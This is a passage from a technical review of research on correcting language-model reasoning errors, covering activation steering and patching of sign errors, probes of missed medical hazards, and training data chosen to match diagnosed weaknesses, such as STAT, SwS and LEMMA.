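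All the stamps push the model toward a minus sign, and wrong minus signs outnumber wrong plus signs by about two to one. One of Qwen's stamps was present before its instruction training. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models learn to expect a minus sign because written mathematics puts a sign before negative numbers but not positive ones.

This analysis explains more about how the models write a sign than about why they write the wrong one. The same layers mostly do the same job in correct and wrong solutions. The analysis doesn't show why Qwen stopped following the alternating pattern at the third term. If layer 79 in Llama amplifies a sign that is already favoured, something earlier must have favoured it.

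### Subtracting the sign direction

The researchers then tried to change the sign. They took the weights that produce the score for "−", subtracted those for "+", adjusted the result for the model's final rescaling step, and shrank it to length 1. Moving an activation along this direction, d, raises the score for a minus relative to a plus. To steer the model, they replaced the output h of each chosen layer with

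h − α(h·d)d

where α is the strength. If a layer's output has a component of 4 along d, α = 1 reduces it to 0 and α = 3 changes it to −8. At the higher strength, a layer that was pushing a minus pushes a plus twice as hard.

They applied this at two late layers of each model. Steering at α = 3 flipped 13 of the 14 minus signs that Llama had written in wrong solutions to the test batch of integration problems. The table combines both batches, except that Llama's wrong determinant solutions and Qwen's correct integration solutions come only from the test batch.

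| Model | Minuses flipped in wrong solutions: determinants | Minuses flipped in wrong solutions: integration | Minuses flipped in correct solutions: determinants | Minuses flipped in correct solutions: integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 33 of 84 | 33 of 61 | 74 of 126 | 64 of 175 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 of 185 | 69 of 91 | 92 of 147 | 86 of 114 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42 of 121 | 21 of 26 | 131 of 138 | 24 of 24 |
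| Qwen-2.5-72B | 11 of 39 | 13 of 35 | 66 of 159 | 0 of 50 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 of 173 | 4 of 108 | 2 of 176 | 0 of 130 |

Steering with a random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of the 923 minuses in wrong solutions, so disturbing the activations in general doesn't explain the flips. But steering also flips correct minuses. In Llama, it flipped nearly all of them and changed none of the 118 correct pluses. In Mistral, it also turned 121 of 138 correct pluses into minuses. In wrong solutions, 9 of Llama's 42 determinant flips changed a correct minus.

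The method would be expected to affect both kinds, because the direction comes from the output weights for the two signs and contains no information about which sign is correct. Subtracting it just before the output is close to lowering the minus token's score directly, so lowering that score would be a more demanding control than a random direction. The method would do far more harm than good if used on every sign, because Llama solved 2,306 of its 2,850 determinants and made a confirmed sign error in only 234.

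The results also concern a single token. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't score full continuations at scale because strongly steered solutions often ended without a readable answer. In the example, Qwen would still have to finish the calculation correctly to turn 323 into 83.

Patching gave further evidence that these layers don't represent correctness. The researchers replaced layer 79's output in Llama's wrong determinant solutions with the layer's average output in correct ones, and 27 of 189 signs flipped. When they averaged only over correct solutions with the same sign as the error, 8 flipped, so much of the apparent repair had come from including solutions with plus signs in the average.

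### Why Phi-4 resists

Phi-4 is the exception in the table. Steering flips almost none of its wrong signs, even though they peak late more consistently than any other model's, at 97% for determinants and 100% for integration.

One reason is that Phi-4 strongly favours its wrong signs. In determinants, the wrong sign's median lead over the right one is 17.8 logits, which makes it over 50 million times as likely. Most of the other models have medians of about 5.5 to 7.5, and Mistral's are 0.5 to 3. Steering cuts Phi-4's lead roughly in half, which isn't enough to change the sign.

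The push towards the wrong sign is also spread across about 15 of Phi-4's feed-forward blocks, and the two that the researchers steered supply only 19% of the blocks' combined push in determinants and 26% in integration. Removing all 15 lowered the wrong sign's lead by an average of only 1.34 logits, so other parts of the network must compensate for the removal or supply most of the lead. Steering one layer did flip 12 of 57 determinant errors at α = 12, which is four times the strength used in the main experiment.

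Agarwal and colleagues conclude that knowing where a model writes a sign doesn't give control over it. That conclusion depends on how they measure localisation. They use how late the lead peaks, which doesn't capture how many layers contribute. In Phi-4, contributions are spread across 15 of the 40 layers, so the model is poorly localised in the sense that matters most for steering.

Other models show milder redundancy. In Llama's integration errors, removing the sign component from the most important layer lowered the average lead by 3.46 logits. Removing it from five layers lowered the lead by 7.09, from 14.61 to 7.52, compared with an average drop of 0.29 for random sets of five layers. Even so, only 1 of 21 signs flipped. Steering worked on the same model mainly because it reversed the layers' effect instead of just removing it.

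In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for why models counteract changes to their activations. They find that activations lie in regions, which they call basins, where later layers tend to undo small disturbances. Steering has a lasting effect only if it moves an activation into another basin. When they adjusted the steering strength to do this, they switched a model from one language to another more successfully than with a fixed strength. Nobody has tested whether this would help with reasoning errors.

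### What the preregistration establishes

Before running the tests, Agarwal and colleagues recorded six predictions for each model and the result that would count as a pass. For example, they predicted that wrong signs would emerge late, and that steering would flip errors but steering in a random direction would not. Of the 29 predictions with a pass mark, 23 passed. Four of the six failures came from Gemma, because the layers chosen in the first batch were not the most important in the second.

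This is stronger evidence than most studies of model internals provide, although the 23 passes are not all of the same kind. Three of Phi-4's passes are for predictions that an intervention would do little. The researchers added Llama's steering test later and label it exploratory. They also chose the pass marks using the first batch of solutions from the same models. The passes show that the findings hold on new problems, but not that anyone could have predicted how an untested model would respond.

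### Repairing the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11

Some errors seem to have a much more precise location. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. The model correctly answered 9.8 when given a plain prompt, but answered 9.11 every time when the same question was in a question-and-answer format.

Sandoval copied activations from the successful format into the failing one. Copying a whole layer produced gibberish. Copying only the output of the attention block at layer 10 fixed the answer, but doing the same at layer 9 or 11 did not. Each attention block in this model has 32 heads, which gather information in parallel. Copying the outputs of any 8 of the 16 even-numbered heads at layer 10 was enough to fix the answer, but copying 7 was not. Copying the odd-numbered heads never worked. Copying activations in the opposite direction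 made the successful format fail. Steering a group of eight suspect neurons had no effect.

The reverse test is good evidence that layer 10 affects this answer. But Sandoval's 1,000 successes out of 1,000 all come from repeating one question at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. They amount to roughly one observation, and the reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% doesn't apply to other questions. Three of the four other pairs of numbers tested didn't produce the error. The fourth, 10.9 and 10.11, did, but the repair failed. The claim that even-numbered heads specialise in numerical comparison is therefore based on a single pair of numbers. The prompts are also unclear, since the appendix gives a question-and-answer prompt as the successful format.

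The repair also needed a run in which the model already had the right answer. In practice, changing the prompt would be easier.

### Errors caused by rewording

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) tried similar repairs on many more problems. They changed the names or rewrote the numbers in 677 school word problems from GSM8K, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". A flip is a problem that the model solves in its original form but gets wrong after the change. Rewriting numbers caused about twice as many flips as changing names.

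For 60 flips from each model, they patched activations from the original problem into the reworded one, one layer at a time. They then tried to repair a larger set of flips by steering with the average difference in activations between the two versions.

| Model | Flip rate | Fixed by patching some layer | Fixed by steering | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | Localised |
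| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | Entangled |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | Distributed |

The labels come from the patching and ablation results. "Distributed" and "entangled" both mean that patching rarely works. They differ in whether removing attention blocks or feed-forward blocks fixes more errors.

Han and colleagues say the labels predict how hard the errors are to repair. But each label applies to only one model, so any other difference between the three models could explain the ranking. The gap between Llama and Qwen is also small enough to be chance. They report no comparison with a random steering direction and no count of the correct answers that steering made wrong.

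The Llama results show that locating an error may not be enough to correct it. Patching at the right layer fixed 72% of the flips, but it used the exact activations from a successful run on the same problem. Steering fixed 12% using activations averaged over many problems, which are all a developer has when facing a new problem.

### Missed medical hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make a model act on information it already holds. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention. The model flagged 65 of these and missed 79. But a probe on its hidden states distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

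Researchers tried several interventions, including some on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through a layer of named medical concepts. The most successful intervention added to the activations the average difference between hidden states for detected hazards and those for missed hazards.

| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
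| Suppressing random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Setting 20 hazard features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Average difference at layer 23, strength 1 (Qwen) | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 (Qwen) | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Average difference at layer 23, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best result, at strength 10, is a net gain of 15 detected hazards, with 60 still missed. The researchers didn't test a random direction at that strength because they ran out of computing time. At strength 5, a random direction fixed 3 misses and lost 9 correct detections, so the gain at strength 10 probably isn't just an effect of disturbing the activations. But this comparison covers only hazards, and the effect on the 256 harmless cases matters too, because a model that called every case urgent would fix all 79 misses and lose no correct detections.

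Basu and colleagues probably overstate the gap between the model's knowledge and its responses when they conclude that it has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but fails to act on it. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the source of a case would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.83. In addition, the program that marked the responses searched for keywords and overlooked many valid warnings. A better program raised the measured detection rate from 45.1% to 72.9% of hazards, so about half of the 79 misses may not have been errors.

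The hazard features may also have failed because they were not specific enough. The tool that extracted them had 1,455 features active at a typical token, compared with at most 128 for Zhao and colleagues' transcoders, so each hazard feature was probably much less specific than a transcoder feature.

### Whether knowing the mechanism gives control

These results support the pessimistic view that researchers can often find where a model holds information about an error without being able to use that information to correct it. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reaches the same conclusion for mathematics. Subtracting the direction that its probe associated with errors raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and strong steering lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model by 6 points. Mixing that model's hidden states equally with those from a correct trace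 reduced its accuracy from 65% to zero. This last result is only weak evidence against a causal role for the error information, because the two traces contain different text and their activations may be incompatible.

Data from Agarwal and colleagues don't support the idea that the details of the mechanism predict which models researchers can correct. They suggest that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers, but Llama, which has the clearest amplifier, was among the easiest models to steer. Qwen has the clearest stamps and was harder to steer than Llama on both tasks.

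A simpler rule fits the results better. Steering works when it shifts the logits by more than the wrong answer's lead. In the test batch of integration problems, steering moved Llama's minuses by an average of 20.7 logits, against an average lead of 14.6 across its errors, and nearly all of them flipped. It moved Phi-4's by 15.1, against an average lead of 22.0, and 3 of 68 flipped. A developer could probably have identified Phi-4 as a hard case without steering it, because the lead is visible in the model's ordinary output scores, and Agarwal and colleagues' map of each layer's contribution already showed that Phi-4's were spread out. This counts against their claim that only an intervention can reveal a model's margins and redundancy. The rule was not among the preregistered predictions, and five models are too few to test it properly.

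Even when a model is easy to steer, developers need a way to identify its errors. On Llama's integration problems, steering flipped 81% of the minuses in wrong solutions and all of those in correct ones. For steering to fix more signs than it breaks, at least 55% of the minuses it is applied to must be wrong. CRV falls far short of that, since most of the steps it flags are correct when it is set to catch nearly all the errors.

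Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, measured how much it would help to detect errors better. They tested four open models on seven kinds of task that repeat a simple operation many times, such as long multiplication or tracking a state through 50 changes. In each task, most errors were of one or two types. At the tokens where errors occurred, the model often held information pointing to both the right and the wrong answer, and certain attention heads made it favour the wrong one. Switching off a single head often restored the right token.

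When the model is highly uncertain about the next token, their correction method uses a small trained network to choose which head to switch off. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 6.8 percentage points. When the researchers supplied the exact locations of the errors, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%, a gain almost three times as large. These tasks are unusually favourable because the same operation repeats and the errors occur at predictable places. Still, the result suggests that, at least on such tasks, the main obstacle is knowing when to intervene.

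## Choosing training problems to match diagnosed weaknesses

Choosing training problems requires a much less precise diagnosis than correcting a wrong answer by changing activations, which means acting on the right token in the right trace. If a model will train on thousands of problems, it may be enough to know which skills or topics it is weak in, and a few badly chosen problems do little harm.

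Several groups have chosen or written training problems to match their models' diagnosed weaknesses, and the models improved, sometimes by a lot. It is much less clear that the diagnosis caused the improvement, because problems that match a model's weaknesses are usually also harder for it, and difficulty alone affects how much a model learns. In the comparison that comes closest to isolating the effect of the diagnosis, it accounted for only a small part of the gain.

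### Naming the missing skills

*Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) presents STAT, a three-stage method in which a stronger model (the teacher) diagnoses a weaker one (the student). The students were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B, and the main teacher was GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used 1,000 of the 5,000 MATH test problems for the diagnosis and measured accuracy on the other 4,000.

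1. *Find difficult questions.* A reward model scores each step of the student's solution. A question counts as difficult if the last step or the average step scores 0.85 or less, or if any earlier step scores 0.7 or less. This stage needs no reference answers.
2. *Name the missing skills.* For each of 500 difficult questions, the teacher reads the student's solution and names the two or three skills that it lacked. It chooses from a fixed list of about 18 skills per subject, such as "modular arithmetic" or "solving equations".
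3. *Build the training set.* In the version called STAT-Sel, each missing skill adds five problems that need it from the MATH training set, so a skill that is missing more often gets more practice. In STAT-Syn, the teacher sees three such problems and writes two new ones. It solves each new problem three times, and the researchers keep the problem if at least two answers agree.

Both versions produce 9,500 question–answer pairs on about 4,000 different questions, and the student learns from them by supervised fine-tuning.

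One example shows why the teacher reads the solution as well as the question. A student had to find a constant k in the equation of an ellipse. It handled the geometry well and reached √(k − 1)/√k = 1/√k, which gives k = 2, but it simplified the equation wrongly and concluded that any value of k would work. The teacher named "solving equations" as the missing skill, so STAT gave the student equations to solve, whereas a method that looks for similar questions would have given it more ellipse problems.

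### How much of STAT's gain comes from the diagnosis

The researchers tested this idea by building two training sets. They used embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, to find the training problems closest to the difficult questions. One set contained these problems, and the other contained new problems that the teacher wrote based on them. A third control used only the hardest two of MATH's five difficulty levels. All the sets in the table were the same size. The table gives accuracy on MATH, in percent, after fine-tuning and then after further training with GRPO.

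| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B, then GRPO | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 45.4 | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary training problems | 45.2 | 47.4 | 56.6 | 61.0 |
| Hardest training problems | 45.6 | 49.4 | 56.7 | 59.0 |
| Similar problems, selected | 46.0 | 50.4 | 57.5 | 59.7 |
| Similar problems, newly written | 48.8 | 49.7 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
| STAT-Sel | 51.5 | 52.2 | 58.4 | 62.8 |
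| STAT-Syn | 50.2 | 51.0 | 59.4 | 61.8 |

After fine-tuning, Llama scores 5.5 percentage points higher when problems are selected by missing skill than when they are selected by similarity. This is the best evidence for STAT, because both methods draw on the same problems and the same teacher-written solutions. When the teacher writes new problems, the lead is only 1.4 points.

Reinforcement learning then removes much of the difference. After GRPO, STAT-Sel leads its similarity-based control by 1.8 points on Llama. On Qwen, the model that was not fine-tuned before GRPO reaches 61.6%, compared with 62.8% for STAT-Sel and 61.8% for STAT-Syn. With 4,000 test questions, the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.8 points. Differences between training runs would add to that, so gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

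He and colleagues emphasise that STAT alone did better than GRPO alone on the Llama models. But their GRPO runs sampled only four attempts per question, so for many questions the attempts were all correct or all incorrect. A larger run might have closed more of the gap.

STAT's average scores also include AIME results that count a problem as solved if any of 64 tries succeeds, which is a poor measure of reliability. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try would be counted as solving it 73% of the time. The AIME sets are also small. STAT-Sel raised Llama's score on the 2024 AIME from 33.3% to 43.3%, which is three more problems out of 30. After fine-tuning, Llama's average across all nine benchmark columns is 4.2 points higher with STAT-Syn than with the newly written similar problems, and 2.6 points higher without the two AIME columns.

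### How accurate the skill labels have to be

The teacher's labels are not very consistent. When GPT-4o-mini checked its own list of missing skills, it marked 70% of them as correct. Claude-3.5-Sonnet labelled the same solutions and agreed on only 43% of the skills. Naming three skills at random from a list of 18 would match about 17%, so the agreement is well above chance, but the two sets of labels would still have produced noticeably different training sets.

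The choice of difficult questions doesn't have to be precise either. He et al. varied the two score thresholds for another student, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Depending on the thresholds, the student had got between 62% and 79% of the flagged questions wrong. Its final accuracy stayed between 55.1% and 56.4% for every filter they tried.

One explanation is that labeling errors average out over 500 questions. The training set depends on how often each skill appears, so a wrong label on one solution matters little if the frequencies are roughly right. Wrong labels would therefore harm STAT much less than they harmed the retries in Hegde's study, where a wrong label led directly to an unsuitable example.

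Another explanation is that STAT's diagnosis isn't very specific to the student. Most of the frequently missing skills were the same for all three students, and the most common were basic ones such as solving equations and manipulating expressions. Extra algebra practice might therefore help any small model on MATH, even without a diagnosis. The researchers could test this by training each student on a different student's skill profile. If that worked just as well, the useful discovery would be a better mixture of problems for small models in general.

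### Writing new problems from failed ones

SwS, the method of Liang and colleagues, takes its diagnosis from reinforcement learning itself. It first trains the model for 200 steps on an ordinary problem set, sampling eight attempts at a time for each problem. If aₜ is the model's accuracy on problem x in epoch t, SwS marks the problem as a weakness according to

F(x) = 1 if max aₜ < 0.5 and the slope of a₁, …, a_T is negative, and 0 otherwise.

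So the model must never have reached 50% accuracy on the problem, and its accuracy must have been falling. The table applies the rule to four invented problems.

| Accuracy in three successive epochs | Highest | Trend | Weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.375 | Falling | Yes |
| 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 | 0.375 | Rising | No |
| 0.625, 0.5, 0.375 | 0.625 | Falling | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Flat | No |

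The last row is odd because Liang and colleagues say the rule captures problems that the model consistently fails to solve. Accuracy that stays at zero has a slope of zero, so the formula as printed excludes those problems. Their program may use a looser version. They found 915 weaknesses for Qwen2.5-7B among the 12,000 MATH problems used for training, and 1,905 for Qwen2.5-32B in a harder set of 17,545.

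A separate model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then lists the mathematical concepts behind each failed problem. For the divisibility problem, these might be "least common multiples" and "counting overlapping sets". SwS recombines concepts within a topic, favouring those that often occur together or have similar meanings. Llama then writes a new problem from each combination.

Topics in which the model fails more often get more new problems. If F_D is the failure rate in topic D and N is the total budget, the number for that topic is

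N_D = N × F_D / (sum of the failure rates of all topics)

If 40,000 training problems are divided among four topics in proportion to their failure rates, topics with rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% get 20,000, 10,000, 5,000 and 5,000 problems. Because the division depends on the failure rate rather than the number of failures, a small topic can receive a large share.

SwS generates new problems from a million concept combinations but discards most of the problems before training. Judge models first check the problems' quality, which removed 78% of them in the 32B experiment. A strong reasoning model then answers each remaining problem several times, and SwS drops the problem unless at least half the answers agree. Next, the model in training attempts the problems that are left, and SwS keeps those the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time. The model then trains for another 600 steps on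 the original set plus the new problems that passed, about 40,000 in all.

SwS's diagnosis is less detailed than STAT's because its concepts describe what a failed problem is about, not how the model went wrong. In the ellipse example, SwS would probably have produced more ellipse problems, as the similarity-based controls in the STAT study did.

### How large the SwS gains are

The main baseline continues training on the original problems for the same number of steps. Liang and colleagues report gains over this baseline, averaged across eight benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025. The headline averages use a single run on AIME, where each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. They also report AIME scores averaged over 32 runs, which the last column uses instead.

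| Model | Headline gain, in points | Gain with 32-run AIME scores |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, teaching itself | 1.2 | 0.4 |

The gain for the 32B model shrinks the most. In the single run, its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 6.7% (2 problems) to 40.0% (12 problems). Over 32 runs, it rose only from 24.6% to 31.8%, so the baseline's score in the single run was low by chance.

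The 7B gain remains large, but its baseline was weak. With the 32-run AIME scores, SwS averages 55.5% and its baseline 47.2%. Open-Reasoner-7B, which other researchers trained from the same base model on a carefully chosen set of human-labelled problems, averages 54.7%. The two projects differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, but the result suggests that a good supply of problems can produce most of the improvement without diagnosing the model.

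In the last row of the table, the 14B model wrote the problems, judged their quality and answered them itself. Its average gain nearly disappears with the 32-run scores, and its AIME scores fell by 1.8 points on the 2024 set and 4.5 on the 2025 set. The model rated its own problems too generously, and it already solved nearly half of them on every attempt. Liang and colleagues suggest that the problems were too easy and that the original training data already suited AIME. In the other experiments, stronger models supplied the problems or the answers, so some of those gains may come from the stronger models' help rather than from targeting the trained model's weaknesses.

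The SwS paper provides some evidence that the method improves the areas it targets. Among the training problems that Qwen2.5-7B had consistently failed, the model trained with SwS solved more than the baseline in most topics, even though the baseline had practised each original problem about four times as often. The advantage was largest in intermediate algebra (20%), followed by geometry and precalculus (5% each).

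### Difficulty as a rival explanation

The model had already trained on the original problems for 200 steps before the baseline began. It had mastered many of them, and GRPO gets no training signal from mastered problems. The SwS model instead received 40,000 new problems, all of which it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. GRPO's signal is strongest at that level of difficulty, so new problems like these would probably have helped regardless of topic.

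Another comparison by Liang and colleagues comes closer to testing the diagnosis. They picked 40,000 problems from Big-Math, a large collection of existing problems, that most resembled the ones Qwen2.5-7B had failed, using the same budget rule for topics. They trained one model on these problems and another on 40,000 random Big-Math problems. The model trained on the selected problems did better on the benchmarks overall and on the competition problems.

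Unlike the main baseline, this comparison gives both models the same number of new problems from the same source, but it doesn't equalise difficulty. The researchers note that the model quickly learned to solve the random problems on every attempt, and then they stopped providing a signal, while the selected problems stayed challenging for longer. This may be an advantage of selecting by weakness, as the researchers believe, but a developer could also find challenging problems by measuring the model's success rate on each, without working out what the failures have in common.

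Another of their experiments shows that difficulty matters even when the diagnosis stays the same. They sorted the SwS problems by how many of eight attempts the model got right, and trained on 40,000 problems from one difficulty level at a time. The easy set (5 to 7 correct) gave the best results at first, but its benefit soon stopped growing. The medium set (3 to 5) and the hard set (1 to 4) improved the model more slowly but for longer. All three sets came from the same weaknesses, so difficulty must have caused most of this difference.

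The difficulty filter also makes the reference answers more accurate. Liang and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems with known answers, using a relatively weak model to supply the reference answers. Its majority answer was right on 94.4% of the problems where at least half its attempts agreed. When they also required the student to reach the same answer on at least a quarter of its attempts, accuracy rose to 97.5%. A student rarely repeats another model's mistake that often, so the filter removes many wrong answers along with problems that are too hard. A fair comparison of targeted and untargeted problems would have to apply the same filter to both.

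The difficulty explanation fits STAT less well. Training on MATH's hardest problems raised Llama's accuracy only to 45.6%, and many of the skills STAT targets are basic. But MATH's levels measure general difficulty, not difficulty for Llama. He et al. don't report how often the student could already solve the problems in each training set, so STAT may still have chosen problems of a more useful difficulty.

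### A control that would separate the two

To separate the effect of diagnosis from that of difficulty, researchers could run SwS twice, once as usual and once with concepts drawn from problems that the model had mastered. The same generator would combine the concepts into new problems in both runs, and both sets would go through the same checks for quality, agreement and difficulty. The researchers would then pair each problem from a weak area with one from a mastered area that the model solved equally often, and train one model on each set.

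If the two models improved equally, the benefit would come from new problems at the right level. If the first improved more, the difference would measure the value of knowing the model's weaknesses. The comparison would need several training runs on each problem set.

The pairing would need some care, because eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. Suppose the model solves 30% of attempts on average in the weak areas and 70% elsewhere. If it solves a problem four times out of eight, that score probably overstates its true success rate when the problem comes from a weak area and understates it otherwise. With a moderate spread of difficulty within each group, the true success rates for such problems would average about 42% in the weak areas and 58% elsewhere, so the paired problems would not be equally hard. (This assumes beta distributions with parameters 1.5 and 3.5 for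 the weak areas, and the reverse for the others.) The researchers could avoid most of this error by choosing candidate problems based on one set of attempts, then matching them by their success rates on a larger, separate set.

Difficulty also changes during training. If the model learns one set faster, that set will soon provide less signal, as happened with the random Big-Math problems. The researchers could replace problems in both sets as the model learns to solve them, so that both sets keep the same average success rate.

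A third training set could show whether a developer needs to diagnose each model or can reuse a list of weaknesses that most models share. Its concepts would come from the failures of a different model of similar ability, and its problems would be matched in difficulty for the model in training.

### Targeted and uniform questions compared

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *IndustryLLM*, ran a more direct comparison while building a language model for industrial purchasing at Alibaba. They used Qwen3.5-2B-Base, which had already been trained on about 2 billion tokens of industrial and general text. The questions test factual knowledge more than reasoning, for example whether a type of optical fibre still meets a standard after its absorption drops by 16%.

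The researchers generated about 113,000 questions from documents in the training data. The model answered each question at least eight times, and a judge model scored the answers and identified their main defect. A question counted as a weakness if its answers scored low and their main defect was wrong knowledge. These questions made up 30.1% of the total.

Three copies of the model were then trained on the same number of tokens. One was trained only on documents, another also on 25,000 questions with reference answers from the model's weak areas, and the last on 25,000 questions drawn uniformly from the whole pool. The table shows the results on 5,000 new questions. A log-probability closer to zero means the model assigns the reference answer a higher probability.

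| Training data | Average log-probability of the reference answer | Judge's average score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | −1.8189 | 2.159 |
| Documents and uniform questions | −1.7417 | 2.206 |
| Documents and weakness questions | −1.7304 | 2.217 |

Targeting helped slightly on both measures. Compared with documents alone, the weakness questions raised the judge's score by 0.058 and uniform questions raised it by 0.047, so about four fifths of the gain came from practising on questions, whether or not they were targeted. On the log-probability measure, that share was 87%. When the judge compared answers to the same question, the targeted model beat the uniform one 51.6% of the time.

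The comparison understates the effect somewhat, because about 30% of the uniform questions were also weaknesses. If the benefit rises in proportion to the share of weakness questions, comparing against a set with none would have widened the gap in the judge's score from 0.011 to about 0.016, which is still small. The researchers trained each model only once and give no confidence interval for the difference, so it might not recur in a second run. They acknowledge that the advantage over random questions is modest and needs testing at a larger scale.

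*IndustryLLM* doesn't match difficulty either, since the weakness questions are by definition the ones the model answers badly. Here that makes the result more discouraging, because the targeted questions benefited from both diagnosis and difficulty and still did only slightly better. But the result may not apply to mathematics. Learning one missing fact often doesn't help with others, while practice at solving equations can help with thousands of problems. The training method also differed, because the model learned from written answers and so could learn something from every question, unlike a model trained with GRPO.

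*TableDreamer* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gain from weakness-guided data, in training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer questions about tables. GPT-4o wrote tables and instructions, then varied them by making the tasks more complex, inventing new tasks, or changing a table's layout. A judge model compared Llama's responses with reference responses on a five-point scale. Examples where Llama scored below 3 counted as weaknesses and became starting points for the next round. Two rounds produced 27,083 examples, and training on them raised Llama's average accuracy on ten benchmarks from 49.07% to 60.69%.

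This beat earlier methods that used over 100,000 examples. But those methods also had less varied tables and tasks, which might explain the difference just as well as the weakness filter does. Isolating the filter's effect would require a comparison with a training set of the same size, drawn from the same rounds of variation, that includes examples Llama handled well. The 49.07% baseline is the model's score before any table training, so it can't separate the benefit of choosing the right examples from that of practising on tables.

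### Targeting combinations of operations

A diagnosis can also describe the operations that a problem requires. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) labelled 9,304 mathematics problems with operations such as arithmetic, counting, tracking constraints and handling boundary cases. A partly trained language model at the Chinese company Baidu failed 50.9% of problems that involved arithmetic, but 75.6% of those that involved tracking constraints and 74.3% of those with boundary cases.

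Most problems required several operations, and some combinations had higher error rates than the individual operations in them. The error rate was 59.4% for problems that required matching a description to the right concept, 59.8% for those that required chaining several steps, and 70.5% for those that required both. Li and colleagues scored the combinations by how weak the model was on them, then sampled synthetic training examples so that the weakest combinations appeared more often.

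Difficulty also complicates this diagnosis. A problem that needs two operations usually has a longer solution than one that needs either alone, which gives a model more chances to go wrong. If each operation fails some of the time, problems that combine them will have higher error rates even if the model has no special trouble combining them. Li and colleagues addressed part of this by testing whether combinations did worse than their pairwise effects predicted, and several did. Comparing problems with solutions of equal length would be another useful check.

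After training, the number of problems that the model solved at least once in 128 tries rose from 2 of 30 (6.67%) to 8 (26.67%) on the 2025 AIME, and from 0 of 30 to 8 on the 2026 AIME. The unsolved problems were probably capability gaps, since the model had almost never succeeded on them before, and the training seems to have brought some of them within reach. But a problem counts as solved after one success in 128 tries, so the model could still fail on it over 99% of the time. The comparison is also with the model before it trained on any of these examples, so the increase combines the effect of targeting with that of the additional training.

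In the same study, a diagnosis showed that the training problems did not need to change. After 200 billion tokens of further training, another version of the model improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, fell from 47.27% to 25.14%. Without the diagnosis, a developer might have concluded that the model's reasoning had got worse and added more reasoning problems.

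The researchers grouped the results by answer format and found a large drop even on multiple-choice questions. They read the outputs and saw that the model often gave the correct answer but kept writing, so the marking program rejected it. On questions with a fixed set of answers, the text passed to that program began with the correct answer 69.25% of the time, up from 50.39% before the extra training, but the program accepted only 37.34% of those responses.

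The cause was a setting in the training code that excluded the marker at the end of each document from the training objective, so the model had not been learning when to stop. Li and colleagues included the marker and repeated the training on the same data. The score rose to 66.44%, while the share of responses that began with the correct answer barely changed, at 69.31%.

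## Training on mistakes and from the point of failure

A failed attempt can show which topics a model needs to practice, and developers can also train on the specific mistake and where it occurred. Researchers have added mistakes and their corrections to the training data, started new attempts partway through failed ones, and rewarded individual steps.

The first two approaches have produced more accurate models than ordinary training on the same problems. It is much less clear that knowing the type of mistake helps, since most of the gains seem to require knowing only that an attempt failed, or roughly where it failed.

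### Adding mistakes and corrections to the training data

Ordinary fine-tuning data contains only correct solutions, so it has no examples of someone noticing an error and going back to fix it. *LEMMA* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) built solutions that contain a mistake and then recover from it. It used problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets, with Llama-3-8B as the student and GPT-4o as the teacher.

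1. The student attempts the problems, and the researchers keep its wrong solutions.
2. The teacher writes more wrong solutions on purpose. For each one, the researchers draw an error type, such as a misread question or a calculation error, from the mix of types they expect on that problem.
3. The teacher marks the first wrong step in each solution, and the researchers delete everything after it.
4. The teacher writes two corrections. One repairs the wrong step and carries on, and the other starts again, possibly with a different method.
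5. The teacher adds a linking passage that explains the mistake. The researchers keep the example if the final answer is right.

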